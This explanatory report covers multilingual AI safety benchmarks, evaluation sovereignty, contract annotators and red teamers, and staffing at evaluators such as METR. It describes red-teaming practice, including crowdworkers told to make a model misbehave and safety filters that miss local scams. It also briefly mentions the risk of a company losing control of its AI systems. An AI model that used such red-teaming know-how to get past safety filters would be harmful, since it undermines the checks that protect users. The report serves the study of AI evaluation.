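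It contains 400 prompts in Taiwanese Mandarin, half harmful and half harmless. Many of the harmless prompts closely resemble a harmful one. For example, one harmful message warns families that eating shrimp with lemon juice produces arsenic, and a similar harmless message explains that it doesn't. A filter that reacts only to the words "shrimp" and "arsenic" would misclassify one of them.

Hsu and colleagues compared their own filter, Breeze Guard, with Granite Guardian 3.3, a general-purpose filter of similar size from IBM. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that the filter caught with the share of flagged prompts that were really harmful. A perfect score is 1. The Breeze Guard figures are for the version that answers without first writing out its reasoning, which did slightly better overall.

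| Category | Example of a local harm | Granite Guardian | Breeze Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | A false notice from the shopping site Shopee asking the user to verify an account | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| Illegal financial advice | An "investment teacher" offering free stock tips on the messaging app LINE | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Medical misinformation | The shrimp and lemon rumour | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Gender discrimination | A list of Taiwanese women's supposed faults, using a local slur | 0.89 | 0.88 |
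| Hatred of ethnic and social groups | Calling someone who haggles "so Hakka", after an ethnic group stereotyped as stingy | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Political manipulation | Local insults for supporters of rival parties | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All categories | | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Granite Guardian scored 0.18 on scams, which means that it caught only about one in ten if it raised no false alarms. It scored 0.87 on AegisSafetyTest, an English benchmark, so a Taiwanese bank that relied on English results would not have known about this weakness. Translating that test would not have helped much either, unless someone had added scams used in Taiwan, such as phone calls telling people to cancel an instalment plan at a cash machine.

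Hsu and colleagues expected international filters to miss Taiwan's political insults, but Granite Guardian got a perfect score on the political prompts. Some of these prompts may be recognisably hostile without local knowledge; one published example wishes death on a whole family. Testing was therefore needed to establish which local harms a general filter misses.

Breeze Guard's lead over Granite Guardian is less impressive than it looks, because Hsu and colleagues trained it on about 12,000 synthetic prompts in the same six categories as the test, and Granite Guardian had no such training. The test also has only 200 harmful prompts across the six categories, so one or two mistakes can noticeably change a category's score. Breeze Guard's local knowledge didn't carry over to ToxicChat, another English benchmark, where it scored 0.39 and Granite Guardian scored 0.65. The local training may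 even have lowered its score there.

Writing prompts in the local language doesn't guarantee this much local content. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian at Northwestern University in Qatar. Its eleven categories, such as violence, self-harm and radicalisation, would suit almost any country. The researchers used only formal Standard Albanian and acknowledge that harmful slang often occurs in dialects and informal speech. They report no model scores, so the dataset provides prompts for an evaluation that still has to be run.

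### Regional groups and their support

African researchers have built up their data over several years. Masakhane and HausaNLP, networks of researchers who work on African languages, produced AfriSenti, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment, and AfriHate, which labels hateful and abusive posts. The pace has since increased, with UbuntuGuard appearing in January 2026, TukaBench in June, and *AfriGuard*, on safe refusals in African languages, in October. Lemofouet and colleagues wrote that benchmarks for African languages remain scarcer than those for other regions, but they did not include TukaBench.

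These projects are not always based in Africa, and they do not always begin in African languages. UbuntuGuard's first author, Tassallah Abdullahi, is affiliated with Brown University in the United States. People first wrote TukaBench's new prompts in English, and the prompts were then translated and adapted. This makes it easier to compare languages but harder to include an idea that exists in only one of them.

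Southeast Asia has more benchmarks, and Singapore's government employs people to make its own tools. Lim, Khoo and colleagues, who mostly work at GovTech, the government's technology agency, wrote *Safe at the Margins* (2025) about trying to make a model respond safely in Singlish, a local creole that mixes English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They retrained SEA-Lion, an open model adapted to Southeast Asian languages, with posts from a popular Singaporean forum and local Reddit groups.

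The paper's summary reports that the training reduced toxicity by 99%, but its results show a smaller improvement. The best-balanced version gave toxic responses to 8.7% of the unsafe prompts, down from 50.5%, a reduction of about 83%. The 99% seems to come from the refusal rate, which reached 99.6%. The improvement is still large, and it was possible because a regional model already existed and its parameters were public.

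IndoSafety covers Indonesian and other languages of Indonesia. SEALSBench contains 266,000 prompts, some of them translated, in nine Southeast Asian languages.

Lemofouet and colleagues list two benchmarks for South Asia, IndicSafe and IndicJR, both by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten leading models with 6,000 prompts on caste, religion, gender, health and politics, translated into 12 languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. It reports that the models' behaviour agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time.

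That number may sound worse than it is. If it measures how often a model received the same safety verdict in all twelve languages, small inconsistencies would add up quickly. A model that departed at random from its usual verdict on 16% of prompts in each language would be consistent across all twelve on only about 12% of prompts. The subject is still valuable, and it is a weakness of the field that so much depends on two authors.

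Latin America is harder to assess. Lemofouet and colleagues name no benchmark from the region, but they were looking for low-resource languages, which Spanish and Portuguese are not. Both are among the ten most common languages in a review by NASK researchers, discussed below. However, the NASK researchers count Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language, because many papers don't specify which they used. A test written in Lisbon would count as coverage for Brazil even if it missed Brazilian slang, racism or fraud. Indigenous languages such as Guarani have very little coverage.

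These groups depend on different kinds of support. GovTech and NASK are public bodies and MediaTek is a large company, so their researchers have salaries, and MediaTek's can also use the company's high-performance computers. Onuoha and colleagues did their audit independently, under the name BASE. They ask funders to pay specifically for conversations written by native speakers, with checks on whether annotators agree, because translation is cheaper and tends to be chosen by default. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), which comes from the AI company Cohere, similarly calls for more support for multilingual datasets and research.

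### China's own system

Unlike regions short of researchers or models, China has its own leading developers, universities, state laboratories and regulators, and by mid-2025 its government registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools. Chinese researchers have also written tests for harms that English benchmarks leave out, including politically sensitive content and local kinds of misinformation. A Chinese regulator and a foreign researcher may disagree about whether a refusal to discuss a sensitive political subject counts as safe.

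Chinese institutions have been quick to launch benchmarks but less reliable at maintaining them. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing about AI, checked on three prominent ones and described the results in *Abandoned?*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter.

SuperCLUE, a leading Chinese benchmarking group, released a safety benchmark in September 2023. The group has since posted updates to its other benchmarks on its website about once a week, but Ding found none about safety. The safety benchmark's public code page had last changed in January 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released Flames, which tests models' values in Chinese, in November 2023. Its code page had not changed since December 2023, and its public ranking still showed the original results.

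The third benchmark was much better maintained. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank with government ties, had published new results every quarter since April 2024, but the tests had become narrower. The first round covered unusual subjects such as a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, while the results published in May 2025 covered only hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. The academy also doesn't say which company received which score, so the public can see trends but can't compare products.

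Ding thinks "abandoned" is probably too harsh. He may have missed some updates, and developers can run some of these tests privately. SuperCLUE had also published a separate security benchmark in December 2024 with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. He suggests that Chinese companies may come to rely on international benchmarks instead. His check is now well over a year old. He did not check American benchmarks in the same way, so his findings can't show that Chinese ones are worse maintained.

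A count of new benchmarks is a poor measure of a country's evaluation capacity, because a safety test that nobody has run since 2023 doesn't measure the models people use today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore rates countries' evaluation work by looking for public records of updates as well as the benchmarks themselves.

### Evaluation sovereignty

Some people argue that every country should be able to judge AI by its own standards. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, calls this "evaluation sovereignty" and defines it as ensuring that "domestic institutions can design, audit, and validate benchmarks" that reflect a country's languages, laws, risks and priorities. She was a research intern at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, at the time.

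Deshmukh argues that a country that imports its tests also imports their blind spots. The mostly American benchmarks that dominate the field affect investment, regulation and what developers try to improve. She gives the example of Indian stereotypes about caste and religion, which the usual Western fairness tests capture poorly. She thinks China could have the same kind of influence over countries that adopt Chinese models and the tests that come with them.

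There is some evidence that imported categories work badly. Onuoha and colleagues describe a project in which local fact-checkers in Kenya sorted hostile posts using a scale designed for several countries. Their agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hausa speakers working on AfriHate, whose categories came from African researchers, reached 0.75. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that the fact-checkers were competent and that the categories caused the low agreement. This is plausible but uncertain, because the Kenyan task was harder and AfriHate's Swahili annotators reached only 0.55.

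One objection to separate national tests is that their scores can't be compared. If a model scores 0.69 in Taiwan and 0.80 on a future Kenyan test, no one can tell whether the model is safer in Kenya or the Kenyan test is easier. Developers could advertise whichever result looked best. They might also ignore a small country's test, whereas a shared test would be harder to ignore.

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, the NASK review (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026), analysed 43 studies covering 111 languages. Some of the studies tested for a single kind of harm and others for as many as 44, and they often gave the same harm different names or definitions. The review found that these differences make it difficult to merge the datasets or draw overall conclusions about a model, and it proposes a common set of categories.

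Shared tests are less comparable than they seem. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five safety benchmarks and finds that scores depended on how the researchers ran the test, so they were not a fixed property of the model. It concludes that the choice of benchmark matters less than whether evaluators report these details and match the test to the claim they want to make. Translation also makes tests less comparable. UbuntuGuard used an identical process for Hausa and Swahili, but the resulting tests differed in quality.

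Safety also differs from most other things that benchmarks measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) explains that researchers traditionally reuse a fixed test to compare results, but that a safety test also involves a judgment about what counts as harm, which depends on the people and setting involved. Countries can agree fairly easily on whether a model has solved an equation, but they will not always agree on whether it has insulted a religion, and a single international score would hide that disagreement.

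The same fact makes evaluation sovereignty open to abuse, because a government that defines harm for itself can define criticism of the government as harmful. Deshmukh wants independent bodies to do the evaluations, which would reduce this risk, but her definition requires only that the institutions be domestic.

The two sides are easier to reconcile in practice, because different risks suit different tests. Almost every country wants models to refuse to help with a bomb or a cyberattack, so a shared test makes sense for those risks, provided native speakers check the translations. Scams, slurs and rumours need local tests, where comparing a country's scores from year to year matters more than comparing Taiwan's with Kenya's. Onuoha and colleagues propose that authors report the size and origin of each language's data and how it was checked, which would help with both kinds of test.

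Sovereignty would also require more than writing tests, because a regulator has to decide what score is good enough, and few have done so. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which examined the rules of places such as Canada, Kenya, Nigeria and Singapore, found thirty provisions that give a national authority the duty to evaluate AI. Another twenty-three set up institutes, toolkits or reports without requiring anyone to use a particular method. These jurisdictions increasingly agree on requiring tests, but most have not addressed what counts as passing.

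## Paid annotators and contract red teamers

An AI company that needs Swahili speakers to test a model can hire them through a data vendor, a firm that recruits annotators and organises their work, instead of working with a university or a regional research group. Companies hire doctors and lawyers in the same way. Contract workers make many of the individual judgements behind safety scores, though they seldom decide what counts as harm.

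### From the client to the worker

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), follows Katya, a pseudonymous worker who had lost her marketing work to AI. She found Mercor, a vendor whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, through a recruiter's LinkedIn post offering copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI system interviewed her. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

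Katya joined several hundred people who were writing questions that a chatbot's users might ask. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. This took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers called the AI company only "the client" and did not explain the project's purpose. They paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her work scoring conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. She had to judge, among other things, whether the chatbot followed instructions and used a suitable tone. Training began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract.

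This work was not specifically about safety, but vendors organise safety work in much the same way. A rater who does not know which product she is testing, or for whom, can hardly tell the client that its instructions omit an important risk.

The instructions can include very fine distinctions. Futurism describes guidelines from the vendor Surge AI, last updated in July 2024, for contractors who train chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. Under the guidelines, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda but could answer a request for a good joke about gay people. A gay contractor who found the joke more hurtful than the essay would still have had to follow the guidelines.

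Contract red teamers sometimes get more freedom. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early project in which Anthropic hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". The workers wrote the attacks and also judged whether the responses were harmful. Such open instructions let workers try attacks that the company has not thought of, but they make the results harder to compare.

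Turning a conversation into an item in a dataset hides some harms. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and found that the way they think about risk leads them to overlook the context, the kind of interaction and the particular user. For example, a question about how many sleeping pills are safe to take is ordinary from most people but alarming from someone who has just mentioned suicide, and a rater who sees only the last message cannot tell which case it is.

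Vendors check the work for speed as well as accuracy. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* lists tasks per hour, error rates, decision speed and idle time among the usual measures at outsourcing firms. Firms can also put workers "on the bench", suspending them without pay while keeping them on call. This pressure probably makes the labels worse. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those with a target time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately.

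### Several judgements, one label

People disagree about what is harmful, so clients often collect several ratings of each item and keep only the majority's verdict. Suppose five people rate a set of chatbot responses, twenty of which contain a coded insult against a minority. One rater belongs to that minority and marks all twenty as harmful. The other four don't recognise the insult and mark them as safe. The finished dataset then lists all twenty as safe, with no record that one rater objected.

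Quality checks can make this worse. If the vendor measures accuracy by agreement with the majority, the annotator who objected to the insult scores 80% and everyone else scores 100%. If the vendor required 90%, it would drop her, leaving nobody to object to the insult in the next batch.

Hiring more raters from the same population doesn't help people whom the majority doesn't understand, because a larger panel only measures the majority's opinion more precisely. Suppose a fifth of a large pool belongs to a minority that always objects to a particular insult, and the other raters never object to it. If the vendor assigns five raters at random to each response, minority raters will outnumber the others on about 5.8% of responses. With 25 raters per response, the figure falls to about 0.04%.

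The obvious remedy is to count each group's votes separately, but this is possible only if the dataset records who the raters were.

### Raters' cultural backgrounds

Few safety datasets report both demographic facts about their raters, such as age and gender, and geographic ones, such as country of birth. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) went through 1,062 candidate records and found eight such datasets.

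The researchers placed each rater in a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in how bad the items were and how strict the raters were. In six of the eight datasets, cultural zone helped predict ratings even after the model accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

Adding the cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6% on average across the eight datasets. Much of that comes from one dataset of images, where the reduction was 18.5%, compared with an average of 2.7% for the other seven. Raters from each culture judged different images in that dataset, so the images may account for some of the apparent effect of culture. Culture and demographics therefore leave most of the disagreement between raters unexplained.

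But a small average effect can hide sharp disagreement about particular items. One comment in the datasets expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked how many more decades it would take to "wise up". Among raters from countries that the survey classes as high in self-expression, all five from traditional countries objected to the comment, and none of the eight from secular countries did. A majority vote among these thirteen raters would pass it.

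To find out how often this happens, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups and estimated, for each item, the probability that most people in a group would call it unsafe. If *k* of *n* raters object, and every rate of objection was equally likely beforehand, the group's true rate follows a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution. For the comment about the Church, the probability that the true rate is above one half is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, in the first group and 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.98, in the second. The probability that only the second group would mostly object is 0.98 × 0.998, or about 0.98. An item counts as culturally sensitive if this probability is above 0.5 for exactly one group.

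By this definition, 11% to 14% of items were culturally sensitive in the four datasets with the most usable data, which Saakyan and colleagues summarise as roughly 10%. The threshold is lenient, because two objections from three raters give a probability of 0.69, which is enough for an item to qualify if the other groups clearly see no problem. With a threshold of 0.7, the share falls to about 3%. Saakyan and colleagues also describe the 10% in their conclusion as a share of unsafe items, but in their results it is a share of all items judged by raters from at least two groups.

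Language models could not reliably replace the missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict whether each group would judge an item unsafe. On the dataset with all four groups, the models did not consistently beat the baseline of labeling every item unsafe. Two models did somewhat better at finding items on which the groups would disagree, so a developer with little money could use a model to decide which items most need a varied panel of raters.

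Even with a varied panel, the developer has to decide whose objections should count for which users. If any group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe, rude criticism of the Catholic Church is unsafe everywhere. Another comment in the datasets praised Uganda for fighting homosexuality. Eleven of fifteen raters from the secular, self-expressive countries objected, but only one of five in another group did. A developer that uses a majority vote makes this decision without anyone noticing.

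### Two labour markets

Vendors recruit routine annotators and experts in very different markets. *Labeling the unbearable*, published by The Standard in Hong Kong, names Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela as places where technology companies outsource labelling because wages are low and many people need work. Working conditions in Kenya are comparatively well documented, partly because workers there have formed a Data Labelers Association, which had about 1,100 members by June 2026.

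The best-known Kenyan contract, between OpenAI and the vendor Sama, has ended. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for each worker, while the workers received about $1.50 to $2 an hour before tax, according to BusinessDay. Workers therefore got at most 16% of the price, and Sama had to pay for managers and offices out of the rest. Sama called $2 a fair wage for the region.

Pay has remained low. Outsource Accelerator's *Kenyan, Ugandan AI workers face low pay despite expertise* reports a 2025 finding by the UN's trade and development agency that many skilled workers in Kenya and Uganda earn less than $2 an hour for repetitive tasks. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the association's president, Joan Kinyua, describes working a full month without pay and having nobody to complain to.

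Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, and more than 1,000 Kenyan workers lost their jobs. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) surveyed 57 data workers around that time. Most had a bachelor's degree, and women reported an average of 20 unpaid hours a month. Another vendor, CloudFactory, has begun to offer three- and six-month contracts on new projects, an improvement by industry standards. The survey was small and voluntary, and WageIndicator ran it with the association while people feared for their jobs, so it may overstate the hardship of Kenyan data workers in general.

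Data workers in rich countries also face poor conditions. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, American data workers reported a median of 29 paid hours a week, which would come to $22,620 a year at the median wage. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents were paid for waiting. Someone who worked the median hours at the median wage and waited another eight hours unpaid would earn $11.76 an hour once the waiting is counted.

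At the high end of the market, vendors compete for professionals. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) and *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) both name Mercor as a leading recruiter. It places doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies that want their judgement to train and grade models.

| Workers | Pay | What the figure measures | Source |
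|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan data workers | 21,850 shillings a month for women, 26,100 (about $200) for men | Average from the main platform or employer, not adjusted for hours | WageIndicator |
| American data workers | $15 an hour | Median in a survey | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Copywriters | $45 an hour or more | Advertised rate | 凤凰网 |
| Specialised professionals | $100 an hour or more | Advertised rate | Malone |
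| Lawyers | $400 an hour | Advertised rate | PYMNTS |

At the advertised rate, a lawyer would earn in half an hour what the Kenyan men earned in a month. But the rate doesn't show how many hours of work there will be, as Katya discovered. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that the people doing the better-paid work include laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many of them may therefore need the work badly.

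AI companies recruit some experts directly instead of through a vendor. OpenAI asked more than 50 experts, mostly specialists in cybersecurity or in keeping online platforms safe, to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Gillespie and colleagues note that AI companies can reward such people with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money. This favours people who can afford to work unpaid.

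### The price of scarce expertise

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers an economic explanation for experts' high pay. As models improve, they all answer a benchmark's easy questions correctly. Only questions near the limit of the best models' abilities still show which model is better, and few people can write them.

In their model, a question's usefulness for telling models apart is

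*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*),

where θ is the difficulty of the question and *c* is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal and falls as they move apart. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked into training data or become predictable. A question at exactly the right level loses half its value if *z* is 0.5. Esposito and Zhang assume that harder questions cost more and more to write, so keeping a benchmark useful becomes steadily more expensive as models advance.

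One source of evidence on pay is data on more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance who worked through micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. On average, they earned about 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35% to 50% more, while those doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjustment for profession, credentials and experience, the pay premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

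These premiums are fairly modest. A lawyer who normally makes $200 an hour would get $230 to $250 at the average premium. Most of the pay gap between an American lawyer and a Kenyan rater must therefore come from what each could earn elsewhere, rather than from a shortage of people who can test AI.

The figures come from a company that sells expert labour and benefits if customers think it is scarce. They cover both training and evaluation, with no separate figures for safety tests.

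Esposito and Zhang's argument is also difficult to apply to safety because it associates hard questions with elite professionals, and a question can be hard for a model but easy for an ordinary person who lives in the right place. The filter that missed most of the scams in the Taiwanese benchmark failed on messages that many Taiwanese shoppers would recognise. A market that pays for degrees and licences may pay little for that knowledge, even when a safety test needs it more than credentials.

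### What testers in China could raise

A tester who finds a serious problem still has to persuade someone to act on it. *Organization Matters* reports interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including staff of technology companies, outsourced testers, university researchers and an outside expert. Eleven said testing began only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a basic flaw would delay the product.

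One outsourced tester recalled that by the fifth day of an exercise, his boss was hinting that the blue team, the defenders, should win. Another recalled that his team made weather software produce false disaster warnings, which managers at first thought might be good publicity. Then the testers got deep enough into the system to pause its weather sensors, and the defenders had no way to fix the weakness. The managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

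Being outnumbered can also discourage testers, and a junior contractor is in a weak position to tell a room of senior engineers that their design is unsafe. One government project set six junior red teamers against seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

In other cases, the instructions limited the search from the start. The outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. A tester at a social media company said that his team divided up a list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. These lists make it easy to show that someone did the test, but they miss insults and bad advice that use none of the listed words.

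An employee of an e-commerce company said her company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender and extra safety would annoy customers. The academic red teamers, by contrast, often took their findings directly to regulators.

The interviewers found participants through social media and personal contacts, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience in red teaming. The study shows several ways an organisation can silence its testers, but not how common they are or whether they are more common in China than elsewhere. It suggests that more testers or better attacks would achieve little where managers have already decided which findings they can accept.

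### Psychological harm

Unlike content moderators, who have to look at disturbing material, red teamers have to help create it. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research explain that a red teamer may have to adopt the persona of a racist or a sex trafficker, plan what that person would ask and then judge what the model produces. They quote one tester's suggested motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They worry about moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own values. Their essay is based on earlier research, mostly about content moderators, and they found very little on red teamers.

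*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) gathers more of the evidence. Red teamers have told researchers and journalists about guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. An experiment supports the idea that pretending to harm someone can itself be distressing. Participants in virtual reality gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was computer-generated, yet they still showed physical signs of stress. The response was weaker but still measurable when the learner communicated only by text, which is closer to attacking a chatbot. However, people in Anthropic's early red-teaming project felt positive about their tasks. This evidence shows that some red teamers suffer, but not what share do or for how long.

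Annotators can face similar harm from labelling existing material. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of the Kenyan association, told AFP (2025) about labellers who zoom in on dead people's wounds and outline them to train an AI system to write autopsy reports. They received no mental health support. According to The Standard, another labeller expected translation work but ended up reviewing images of dismemberment and drone strikes.

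A woman interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that men originally checked AI-generated pornography at her company, but managers gradually gave the work to women after the men complained that it was affecting their health and sex lives. This is largely one person's account, and only two of the 17 participants were women, so it may not be typical. Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support, and one tester said his employer left staff responsible for their own mental health.

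Pendse and colleagues propose protections borrowed from other professions. Actors use "de-roling" routines to leave a character behind, and talk through difficult scenes with colleagues. Red teamers could do the same and use a separate computer profile for attacks. Managers could vary assignments, as social work agencies do to prevent exhaustion, and employ current or former red teamers to notice when someone is struggling. A professional body modelled on the American actors' union could bargain for recovery time and arrange health insurance for people who move from contract to contract.

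Simpler measures include content warnings, breaks and the right to refuse a topic. Their value depends on the worker's contract. A break costs a worker money if she is paid by the task, and few people will refuse a topic if they expect to be left without work as a result. Only 23% of the American data workers surveyed had health insurance from their employer. Confidentiality agreements may stop people from describing their work to a therapist or a friend, although Pendse and colleagues think many agreements would not cover the tester's feelings. Gillespie and colleagues caution against assuming that workers are well because they don't use support services. Organisers of one public red-teaming event called it safe because nobody had visited the on-call therapists, but people also stay away because of stigma or because they don't realise they need help.

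### The vendors' case and its critics

Vendors can offer AI companies more testers, and a wider variety of them, than most employers could. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. In *Adversarial Red Teaming Data*, Appen promises crowds and specialists who will find weaknesses that automated testing misses, before a product's users do. A large workforce with common instructions and several layers of review can also judge thousands of responses by the same standard, which a dozen invited experts could not do.

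The work also brings income to places that need it. One of the first Kenyans on the platform Remotasks earned $10 to $20 an hour in 2020 and soon left his job at CloudFactory, according to WageIndicator's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Even in the 2026 survey, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the Kenyan minimum wage for similar jobs.

Critics dispute how much these benefits are worth. The Remotasks worker's pay fell as more people joined. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, Kanyugi said vendors have little reason to pay more, or even to pay what they owe, because they can always replace a worker who leaves. The minimum wage is also low for people who must buy their own internet access, electricity and insurance. When WageIndicator included such costs, only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough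 to live on.

Giving workers the same instructions makes their work more consistent, but it also means they will all miss what the instructions leave out. Rapid turnover adds to the problem, because a worker who has learned to recognise a certain kind of harm takes that knowledge with her when her contract ends.

Vendors differ in how much scrutiny they accept. In 2023, Sama invited Fairwork, a research project that rates employers against minimum labour standards, to assess its work, and Fairwork (2025) later published a follow-up on Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda. More often, vendors scrutinize their workers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (October 2026) reported an accusation that Scale AI was spying on its trainers.

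Vendors usually defend low wages by comparing them with pay for other local jobs, while critics compare them with the cost of living or with what the client pays. Both comparisons can be accurate, but the client's price gives some idea of what better pay would cost. If Sama had raised its workers' pay from $2 to $4 an hour and charged OpenAI for the whole increase, OpenAI would have paid $14.50 an hour instead of $12.50.

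## How many people do this work, and who is leaving or joining

A data vendor can often replace an annotator within days. Specialists who test frontier models are much harder to find, and AI companies, independent evaluators and governments all try to hire them.

### Headcounts

Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff by its own count, more than three times as many as in May 2024. METR had 35 people in summer 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) ("Even $500,000 a year can't attract staff"), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff, so its total was probably a little above 35 by November.

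| Organisation | Count | Who is included | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | More than 30 | Technical researchers | May 2024 |
| AISI | More than 100 | Technical staff | 2026 |
| METR | 35 | All staff | Summer 2026 |
| METR | 32 | Technical and operations staff | November 2026 |

These figures overstate the number of testers. AISI's technical staff also work on safeguards and alignment, and METR's technical staff also study how much AI is speeding up its own development.

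The number of people doing this work outside the companies is more likely to be in the hundreds than the thousands. If Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the US centre each had as many people as METR, those four, METR and AISI would together have about 275. This rough estimate leaves out universities and the smaller government institutes.

The biggest unknown is how many people do evaluation at AI companies, because staff there often combine it with other safety research and any count would depend on whom it included. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be advancing faster than people can control it. The signatures give some idea of how many employees are worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many test models.

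### Pay and the shortage of people

METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, a job advertisement from August 2026, offers between $286,000 and $503,000 a year. The person hired will connect models to the software that lets them act as agents, run them on METR's tasks, check the results and write them up for readers ranging from regulators to X users. METR wants a strong software engineer who works fast and notices small errors, the kind of person AI companies also want.

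METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs." But *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. That is over twice the top of METR's range. The comparison is rough because it sets a company-wide average against the salary for one job, and an employer's costs can include more than salary. Stock could account for much of the gap, since Chris Painter, METR's president, says METR's pay is close to the companies' but includes no stock.

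Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, would like METR to be many times larger. She told Business Insider that it can raise the money but is limited by the supply of suitable people. Her colleague Neev Parikh said the shortage already restricts what METR can study, particularly questions about how models reason internally.

METR's hiring requirements partly determine how severe the shortage is. Applicants may face a coding test, take-home work, several interviews and a trial of about two days. Technical staff have to be in the Berkeley office three to five days a week. METR can probably sponsor a visa, but a good engineer in Nairobi or Warsaw would still have to move to one of the most expensive parts of the United States.

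Governments have less to offer recruits. The US centre's $10 million budget would pay for 34 people at the bottom of METR's advertised salary range, or 19 at the top, leaving nothing for computing. It can employ more than 34 people only by paying some of them less than METR's minimum. AISI has a much bigger budget and has hired senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. It also advertises priority access to the best models, which few other employers outside the AI companies can promise.

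### People who moved

Many of the best-documented moves are between companies or from one evaluator to another, and a move between evaluators doesn't change the total number of people doing this work. Anthropic in particular has gained staff this way. In Fortune (2025), the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures cover all engineers, not only those who work on safety evaluation.

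Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool or subvert machine-learning systems, was one of those who went to Anthropic. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind after seven years and would continue the same research at Anthropic for a year.

In the late summer of 2026, METR recruited from both companies. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, and that the public will not support limits on AI development unless it can see what is happening inside the companies. A company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside finding out. He wants to show that independent checks are possible.

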